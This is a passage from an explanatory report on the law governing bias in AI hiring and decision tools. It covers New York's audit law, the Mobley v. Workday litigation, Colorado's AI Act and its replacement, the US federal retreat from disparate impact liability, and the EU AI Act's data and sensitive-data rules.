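Wright and colleagues, who are critical of how the law works, describe a rationale for it that doesn't depend on an audit proving a tool fair. Applicants who know how a tool treats different groups can decide whether to apply, and vendors who know that their figures will be public have a reason to improve them. The law also creates work for auditors, who can develop better methods over time, and it reveals information that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally see only after someone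 had complained of discrimination.

Applicants have probably gained the least. They have trouble finding the audits, usually can't insist on an alternative to the tool, and have nothing to compare the figures with, because no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters. When Amsterdam measured bias among its caseworkers, it found that they were biased too.

The argument that the law allows outside scrutiny is stronger. Before the law, researchers could rarely see how a commercial hiring tool's results differed between groups. Gerchick's team could criticise 116 audits only because employers had to publish them, and it has released the results as a dataset. More than half of those audits included at least one figure unfavourable to the tool, so they were not simply advertising.

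The main risk is that a weak audit reassures people more than it should, as the news reports did in 2023. This seems a reason to describe the audits accurately and improve them rather than abolish them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits and results at the thresholds employers actually use. They also recommend calculating selection rates for applicants whose sex or race is unknown, which would take little work because the employer already has the numbers. If all 40 unrecorded applicants in the example were women, a reader who knew that the tool had selected ten of them could calculate a ratio of 0.79. Without that number, the ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.21.

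## Workday and Colorado: discrimination law applied to software

New York's law makes employers publish figures about their hiring software but lets them keep using it whatever the figures are. Americans have tried two ways of making discriminatory software unlawful. Job applicants are suing Workday, which makes hiring software, under discrimination laws much older than its products. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take care that their AI did not discriminate, but replaced it before it took effect.

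### The claims against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that the plaintiffs question whether anyone read the applications. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it to prefer similar people, as Amazon's abandoned software did. Workday disputes this.

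Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, so software with no record of his race could have inferred it. The software could therefore have discriminated by race, but not necessarily against him, since the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested tended to favour candidates from such colleges.

A long run of rejections is also weak evidence of discrimination, because most applications do not lead to an offer. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. To show discrimination, the plaintiffs have to compare how the tools treated different groups.

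### What the judge has decided

| Date | Ruling by Judge Rita Lin, federal court in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can be liable as an agent of employers, but not as an employment agency. The claims of intentional discrimination fail. |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can provisionally join together in an age discrimination claim. |
| June 2026 | California law can cover applicants in other states, and a claim about indirect signs of disability can proceed. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants fails because the plaintiffs did not follow the procedure for adding it. |
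| July 2026 | Workday cannot immediately appeal a ruling that lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. |

Judge Lin has not decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage. Several of her rulings were on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if everything in the complaint were true. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" A judge who denies one decides that the law could cover the alleged conduct, without deciding whether it took place.

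The July 2024 ruling matters most for other software companies. Workday does not employ the people its tools assess. Judge Lin had dismissed Mobley's first complaint but allowed him to amend it. According to See and Tyman's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, then filed a brief supporting his argument that a vendor can be directly liable. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) explains. Judge Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she relied heavily on how much the software allegedly decided by itself. A vendor whose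 product only stored applications would probably not be an agent on this reasoning.

The May 2025 ruling gave preliminary approval to a collective action, which, unlike a class action, includes only people who opt in. It is open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's platform had denied an employment recommendation since 24 September 2020, according to *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025). Courts grant such approval "almost routinely", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) reasoned that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. It added that Workday could later present evidence that the applicants' situations differed and ask for each to sue separately.

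In June 2026, Workday argued that California's law could not protect, for example, a Texan applying for a job in Texas. Judge Lin disagreed because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A state's law may therefore protect applicants across the country if the vendor is based in that state.

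No judge has approved a class action against Workday, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported after that ruling that one would be heard in court. The plaintiffs did not ask for one until 14 September 2026. Their request covers claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

### Showing that the software caused the difference

The three steps of a disparate impact claim under Title VII concern causation, business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

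Unequal results alone do not satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery workers were mostly non-white and the company's other employees mostly white. The Supreme Court held that they had to identify the specific hiring practices responsible for the disparity. In 1991, Congress overrode the decision's rule on who must prove the business justification but left this requirement in place, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explains.

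The requirement makes sense for hiring software because a person usually makes the later decisions. Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs. The software recommends 300 from each group, and recruiters then interview 150 of the younger candidates and 90 of the older ones. Recruiters have interviewed 15% of the younger applicants and 9% of the older ones, but the software caused none of the difference.

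Workday's latest arguments focus on this step. On 10 November 2026 it asked Judge Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday says the case concerns three separate features, which compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. It adds that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If that is right, it is harder to treat Workday's AI as a single practice with one effect.

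Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the people in the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over don't contain it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If the age data are missing, that could be a serious problem for a claim about age.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that a rejection doesn't prove the software was involved. But most applications fail anyway, so a list of failures from both kinds of employer cannot show that the features made no difference. A better test would compare the success rates of younger and older applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

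### Business necessity

If the plaintiffs prove that a tool caused a disparity, the next question is whether the tool measures something the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, gives an example from her time at the EEOC, which she chaired from 2021 to 2025. A trucking company had refused to hire women as drivers because they failed a test. Many of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. The EEOC won relief for the women in 2021.

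Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection procedure that disadvantages a group by race or sex as discrimination unless someone has validated it by gathering evidence that it is related to job performance. For a tool that scores résumés, the evidence might show that people with high scores go on to do the job better than people with low scores.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion would require only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and would have courts presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Duke Power might well have won under this standard, since it could have said it wanted a better-educated workforce. A tool that matches résumés to job postings would almost certainly pass.

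Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would help against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against a claim based on the software's effects. For example, an unbroken employment history can look like a qualification, but people with serious illnesses are more likely to have gaps. The disability claim that Judge Lin allowed to proceed concerns such proxies for disability.

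At the third step, claimants must identify a better alternative to software they usually cannot inspect. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to look for problems themselves before anyone sued.

### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado AI Act, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including both discriminatory treatment and discriminatory impact. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it might pose. Companies using a system had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and tell the people affected. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado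 AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) sets out these duties.

Reasonable care is an easier standard to meet than freedom from bias, because a company could have met it even if some bias remained. But the governor, Jared Polis, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had reservations about the law, and legislators postponed it until 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. It argued that the law violated free speech, burdened trade between states, was unconstitutionally vague and denied people equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, relying only on equal protection. It alleged that the law forced companies to discriminate to avoid unequal results. It also alleged that the law permitted intentional discrimination by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants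 to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Justice Department officials described the law as an attempt to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026), a complaint similar to the one behind the federal purchasing rule on unbiased AI. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until he had finished writing regulations and the court had ruled on the injunction xAI would then request. That put the dispute on hold, and the legislature then changed the law.

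### The law that replaced it

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies must tell people before using automated technology that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's part in it and offer a meaningful human review. In the University of Washington's experiments, people mostly followed biased AI recommendations, which suggests that such a review may not correct much of the bias.

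The new law also states that developers and users of these systems can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that liability depends on each company's share of the fault, and that a company cannot pass its liability to another by contract. This settles whether a vendor can be responsible, a question that took Mobley 17 months of litigation. But only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and he must usually give a company a chance to correct a violation that was neither knowing nor repeated.

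EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the original law, thinks the change may leave xAI with nothing to sue over. If so, the suit may end without a ruling on the Justice Department's constitutional argument. Such a ruling would affect many more laws than Colorado's.

### Whether preventing disparate impact requires discrimination

An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability gives employers an incentive to discriminate. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that can be liable for unequal results will adjust its decisions to make the results more equal, which requires considering race or sex. The opinion argues that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate, the government cannot press employers to do so either. It also treats a neutral rule as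 intentional discrimination if someone adopts it to change the racial balance.

Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer can keep a requirement that disadvantages a group if the requirement is related to the job and no alternative would discriminate less. The law protects people of every race and both sexes, so an employer that favoured women to improve its figures would risk a claim from men. She says the Justice Department has no evidence that the law forces employers to favour some groups. She also rejects the department's use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court decision about voting districts, because that case concerned deliberately race-based boundaries.

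In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate impact liability in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They said it is constitutional and that looking at effects can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised intentional discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is the New Haven fire department, where fear of a disparate impact claim led the city to act on race. But the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so the law already limits such decisions. The office answers that employers have an incentive to act on race even when they misjudge the law.

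Efforts to make AI fairer can produce unequal treatment. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased language models' preference for women over equally qualified men. No law is known to have caused this preference, and a man rejected because of it could challenge the decision as disparate treatment.

### Choosing between two equally accurate models

Suppose an employer is choosing between two models to screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Neither model uses the applicants' sex. Model A gives a lot of weight to an unbroken employment history, and Model B relies more on a short work test. The employer tries both on past applicants whose later performance it knows.

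| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 400 | 400 |
| Selected applicants who did the job well | 300 | 300 |
| Men selected | 260 | 220 |
| Women selected | 140 | 180 |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The models make the same number of mistakes, but about different people, so they are equally accurate. Under the usual understanding of Title VII, the employer should choose Model B. If it used Model A, a woman could show that the model causes a disparate impact, and the employer could reply that it predicts performance. She could then point to Model B and win if the employer refused to switch.

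The Justice Department has said that Colorado's law would force AI models to "produce false results". That objection fails here because Model B is right as often as Model A. Model B also applies the same rules to men and women, so a man with a good work test result gets the same score as a woman with the same record.

The equal protection objection is harder to dismiss. If the employer picks Model B because it selects more women, sex played a part in the choice, and 40 fewer men get through. With a fixed number of places, some people lose out whichever model the employer chooses, although the state attorneys general write that civil rights laws "do not pit some people against others".

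Even so, the case for Model B seems stronger. No applicant is entitled to be assessed by Model A when another model predicts performance just as well. The employer also makes this choice before anyone applies, whereas New Haven threw out results that firefighters had already earned. The Supreme Court said in that case that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

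The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion still requires claimants to identify an equally effective alternative, but it limits liability to irrational or arbitrary practices. Model A predicts performance, so the employer could apparently keep it. If the employer switched to Model B to select more women, the opinion's reasoning would expose it to a claim from men. The employer's safest course would therefore be never to compare the models' effects on men and women, even though the comparison takes little effort and reveals a way to treat women better with no loss of accuracy.

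Two changes to the example would strengthen the objection. The employer could keep Model A and lower the threshold for women until it selected 180 of them. It would then reject some men with higher scores than women it accepted, which is disparate treatment. Or Model B might be slightly less accurate, with 290 good choices out of 400 instead of 300. Under Title VII, a woman would then struggle to show that Model B was equally effective, so the employer could probably keep Model A. Colorado's duty of reasonable care did not itself specify how much accuracy a company should give up to reduce a disparity. That gives some support to xAI's complaint about vagueness, although the attorney general's regulations might have settled the question.

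### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop pursuing disparate impact liability, which he called contrary to equal protection. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that the EEOC moved to halt its investigations of such claims. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal money.

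On 4 June 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that commits it to following the president's order, according to K-12 Dive. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

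The government is also giving up data that could reveal discrimination. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' sex and race each year in ten broad job categories. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC proposed in July to end the requirement, arguing that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and the burden on employers is too great. The EEOC voted two to one to give final approval on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports could point investigators to employers worth examining, though they could not show directly whether a screening tool was biased because they do not cover rejected applicants.

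### What states and applicants can still do

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion does not eliminate private claims or claims under state law. The 14 attorneys general, who do not include Colorado's, say they will continue to enforce their states' laws.

The constitutional argument threatens these claims more than the loss of federal enforcement does. The Equal Protection Clause also binds states, so if the Supreme Court accepted the Justice Department's reasoning, state laws against disparate impact by race or sex would be in danger too. Age claims are less exposed, because American courts allow governments much more freedom to distinguish by age than by race. The age collective, the most advanced part of Mobley's case, may therefore be least at risk from this argument.

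Claims Journal reports little litigation over AI hiring tools, perhaps because many applicants don't know when employers use them and because suing over new technology is complicated. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, an essay by four law professors, argues that current doctrine is poorly equipped for the ways AI may reinforce inequality between groups (Banks et al., abstract on Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

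Judge Lin will hear arguments on the class action and the age collective on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its more than 15,000 members would have to pursue their claims individually, and few people could afford to investigate Workday's software over one rejected application.

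## The European Union's data rule: from error-free data to best efforts

Colorado replaced its duty of care before anyone had to comply with it. The European Union has kept a comparable duty in its AI Act of 2024 but has postponed the date when the duty applies. The Act's heaviest requirements fall on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and the courts. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) reports that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

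Article 10 of the Act covers the data that developers use to train and test these systems. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required the data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Under a literal reading, one wrong date of birth among a million records would have put a hiring tool in breach.

Even a developer that met this standard could have built a biased system, as the maker of the hospital risk score did with accurate cost records.

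### Who objected, and why the wording changed

The technology industry objected first. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), its European trade association, wrote that the requirement would be "almost impossible to achieve in practice". It argued that whether data are representative depends on how a customer uses the system, which the developer may not know. It also said that completeness and a zero error rate had no agreed definition, and that developers sometimes need faulty data because a system trained only on clean records may fail on messy ones in use.

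Most of the governments that commented on the paragraph agreed. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a partly redacted collection of their comments, shows nine asking for softer wording. The Czech government wrote that "perfect data which are complete and free of errors do not exist" and proposed "reliable" instead. Sweden pointed out that software for detecting hate speech may have to learn from "dirty" data. Portugal called the obligation potentially unrealistic, but also complained that parts of the article were too vague, asking whether data with "appropriate statistical properties" had to represent the whole population or only the people a system would assess. Only Austria wanted to go further and also require data to be up to date, diverse and inclusive.

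The Commission had apparently never meant the words literally. According to the Czech comments, its officials had explained at workshops that developers did not have to ensure that data were "100%" error-free. The proposal's preamble called only for data that were "sufficiently" free of errors. The Czechs replied that nobody could tell from the article itself that "no errors" meant "no relevant errors".

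France began chairing the governments' negotiations in January 2022 and circulated a new draft. The covering note, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), acknowledged that data sets "can never be completely free of errors". The draft added the phrase "to the best extent possible", which remained in the final law. The table compares the proposal with the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*.

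| | Proposal, April 2021 | Article 10 since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and gaps | "Free of errors and complete" | "To the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| Coverage of groups | "Representative" | "Sufficiently representative" |
| Looking for bias | Examine the data for possible biases | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination |
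| Acting on bias | No express duty in this article | Take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" it |

The final law is therefore less strict about errors than the proposal, but stricter about bias. Under the proposed Article 10, a developer could have found and recorded a bias in its data without having to correct it. The Commission's summary above the current text still describes the data as "free of errors", without the best-efforts qualification.

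### What developers have to do

A company building a tool to rank job applicants would have to record where its data came from and how its staff labelled and cleaned them. It would have to state its assumptions about what the data measure, and assess whether it has enough suitable data. It would also have to examine the data for bias, take measures against any it found, and identify gaps in the data that prevent it from complying. The data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the tool, so American résumés might be unsuitable for a tool sold to Spanish hospitals.

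The duty to state assumptions could be useful. If the maker of the hospital score had been required to write down that it used medical spending to measure medical need, someone might have asked whether equally ill patients cost the same.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to the requirements that the data be free of errors and complete. The data must be sufficiently representative however hard that is to achieve, although people can disagree about what counts as sufficient. Meding notes that even representative data may not be enough, because they can still reflect an unequal society or include too few people from a small group.

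Poland had asked the negotiators to clarify "bias" and to indicate when it is acceptable, but the Act does not define the term. Meding notes that the English text also leaves unclear whether a developer must look for biases that are likely to lead to discrimination or only for those that certainly will. The German version supports the first reading. On either reading, the severity of the harm is not part of the test. A face-matching error that leads to a wrongful arrest, for example, may be unlikely but very harmful. The separate duty to manage risks, in Article 9, does include severity.

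Meding's main criticism is that Article 10 regulates the data a system learns from more than the decisions it makes. That is true of the wording, but the gap may be smaller in practice because Article 10 also covers test data, which developers use to find out what a system decides. Developers must also document the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", which would be pointless unless they had compared results between groups. Meding, however, reads the documentation rule as adding no new duty to make such comparisons.

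### Who decides how much bias is too much

Article 10 sets no numerical limit and names no fairness measure. Suppose the hiring tool selects women at 85% of the rate for men. In New York, a reader of the audit would compare that figure with the four-fifths rule, but a European developer has no official benchmark. The developer could instead choose equalised odds or predictive parity, and Meding warns that developers may pick whichever measure makes their system look fair.

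The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. European product laws usually set general requirements, which standards bodies turn into specifications. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards for managing bias and for the quality of data sets. These could specify which measures to calculate, how many people a test needs from each group and what to write down.

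Standards are less likely to settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable. DIGITALEUROPE warned in 2021 that risks to fundamental rights are more subjective than risks to safety and depend more on how people use a product. A difference in selection rates can also be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for it, and the people writing a standard for every employer cannot judge each employer's reason.

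Courts and equality bodies, the national institutions that deal with discrimination, will make those judgements. Under the Act, equality bodies can obtain the documents that developers must keep, and can ask for a test of the system if the documents are not enough. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights already made such a judgement under ordinary discrimination law in September 2023, when it concluded that the dating app Breeze was allowed, and indeed obliged, to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that Breeze then lacked the legal permission it needed to use sensitive data for this purpose.

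### Why a test for racial bias needs data on race

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids organisations to process certain sensitive kinds of personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can test for bias against women without a special exception, but needs one to test for bias against Black women.

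Van Bekkum illustrates the problem with an invented case based on a real audit of the Dutch student finance agency. Students who live with their parents receive a smaller grant, so some falsely register another address. The agency uses software to pick out possible fraudsters by their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Any of these could be a proxy for a student's ethnicity, even though none reveals it directly.

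Suppose the software flags 60 of 200 students from an ethnic minority (30%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%). The agency could not see this gap unless its records included ethnicity.

The GDPR allows the use of such data with a person's explicit consent, but that consent is often not valid. A job applicant, for instance, may not feel free to refuse. Van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided an exception for correcting bias. The AI Act created such an exception in 2024, in what was then Article 10(5), but only for developers of high-risk systems.

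### The six conditions of Article 4a

An amending law of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it. The text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer may use sensitive data only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and must meet all of these conditions:

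- Other data, including synthetic (artificially generated) or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer technically limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised staff who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
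- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The conditions sensibly protect people whose ethnicity is on file, but some make testing harder. Van Bekkum notes that developers can only create realistic synthetic data from a sample of real data, so they may need the exception even if they plan to use synthetic data instead. The ban on giving others access to the data could also make it difficult to hire an independent auditor, which New York requires.

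Deleting sensitive data after correcting a bias is risky because the correction may not last. Amsterdam's welfare model passed its test after reweighting and then showed new gaps in the live pilot. A developer that had deleted its sensitive data after the first test would have to collect more to find the new gaps. Spain suggested in 2021 that developers might need to keep a fixed set of data for a long time to monitor bias properly.

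"Strictly necessary" also means using as few people's data as possible. In the student grant example, a random sample of 500 students would very probably reveal a gap between 30% and 10%. But if the true rates were 12% and 10%, the agency would need roughly 6,400 students for the gap to be statistically significant, more than the 1,000 in the example. A developer looking for a smaller bias therefore has to hold sensitive data on more people, and van Bekkum warns that the danger of a breach grows the longer it keeps the data.

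The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI. An employer could therefore test how a tool it has bought treats its applicants, and a dating app such as Breeze could check for ethnic bias. But under Article 4a this wider permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so an employer can choose not to test. Employers that do want to test for ethnic bias still have to persuade people to state their ethnicity, and New York's audits suggest that many may decline.

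In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave a joint opinion on the Commission's draft. They supported the aim of the extension but wanted to keep the test of strict necessity, which the draft had loosened to mere necessity. They also wanted the wider permission limited to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final text largely meets the first request, since it requires strict necessity throughout. It only partly meets the second, because it covers any bias likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, however minor the harm.

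The same amending law also delayed the duties in Article 10, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Commission had argued that companies needed the technical standards first.

### Duties of result and duties of effort

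Lawyers in France and several other countries distinguish a duty of result from a duty of effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel has a duty of result, and breaches that duty if the parcel doesn't arrive, however hard he tried. A doctor usually has a duty of effort, which means she must treat her patient competently but doesn't breach her duty merely because the patient stays ill.

China made a change similar to the EU's. Its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to take "effective measures" to improve the data in these respects and to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex and other characteristics. This wording may be stricter than a duty to make best efforts, since a regulator could say that measures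 that failed were not effective.

In March 2024 India's technology ministry used absolute wording, advising online platforms to ensure that their systems, including AI models, did not permit any bias or discrimination. The advisory followed a row over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. It also told companies to get government permission before releasing undertested models. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement but kept the sentence on bias. Lawyers have questioned whether the advisory is legally binding, and it gives no test for bias.

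The Council of Europe's March 2026 recommendation to governments is not legally binding. It encourages them to act against discrimination by AI, including by reviewing their rules on collecting data about race, but does not require a bias-free result.

| Rule | What it asks for | Legally binding | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Error-free, complete data | Never became law | Result |
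| AI Act, Article 10 | Examination for bias, appropriate measures, sufficiently representative data | From December 2027 | Mostly effort |
| China's rules, 2023 | Effective measures against discrimination | Yes | Effort |
| India's advisory, 2024 | No bias or discrimination | Doubtful | Result |
| Council of Europe, 2026 | Action by governments | No | Effort |

Article 10 mostly imposes duties of effort, but some of its requirements go further. A developer must actually examine its data, not just try to. The requirement that data be sufficiently representative is also closer to a duty of result.

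### The case for an absolute rule

A person wrongly rejected by a biased system loses the job whether or not the developer was careful. Under a duty of result, she would only have to show the bias, while under a duty of effort she may have to show what the developer should have done differently, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. A duty of result would also give developers a stronger reason to improve on normal industry practice, or to keep a doubtful product off the market, because they could not use that practice as an excuse.

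Amsterdam's experience partly supports this argument. The alderman's demand for certainty stopped a welfare model whose pilot results were worrying, though nobody required the same certainty of the caseworkers who took over again. A duty of effort might have given the team more time to refine the model.

An absolute rule offers clarity only if it names something measurable. The Commission itself did not read the EU's original wording literally, even though it looked clear. India's advisory prohibits "any" bias without defining it, so a company cannot tell whether it must provide equal selection rates or equal error rates, and it generally cannot provide both when base rates differ between groups.

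### The case for a duty of effort

Developers can comply with a duty of effort, and an inspector can check whether they have by asking for their tests and records. Such a duty also gives developers less reason to avoid testing for bias. If any bias breaks the law, a company that tests its system may produce evidence against itself. New York's employers had a similar reason not to publish their audits.

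A duty of effort can also allow credit for partial success. For example, the new label for the hospital score removed most, but not all, of its bias, so under an absolute rule the improved score would be as unlawful as the old one. A duty of effort would count the improvement in the manufacturer's favour, though the manufacturer could still be asked why it had not done more.

The danger of a best-efforts rule is that companies will produce paperwork instead of reducing bias. New York's enforcement department overlooked many potential violations of a law with fairly specific requirements, and a duty to take "appropriate measures" would be harder to enforce. Legislators can also keep lowering the effort they require. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to support this,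 without having to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

There is little direct evidence on how well a duty of effort reduces bias in AI, because Colorado's never took effect and the EU's has not started. China's has been in force the longest. Technical requirements issued by its standards committee in 2024 say that at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 items of training data must be free of listed kinds of harmful content, including discriminatory content. This shows a duty of effort can have a measurable limit. But the limit covers only offensive material in the data, and a model trained on data that meets it could still mark down applicants for their name or dialect.

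Developers' duty to make an effort will apply alongside an older EU duty to achieve a result. The 2000 directive on racial equality prohibits direct discrimination, whatever the employer intended. If a hiring tool scores applicants lower because of their ethnicity, an employer that rejects them on that basis can lose in court, even if the developer did everything Article 10 requires.
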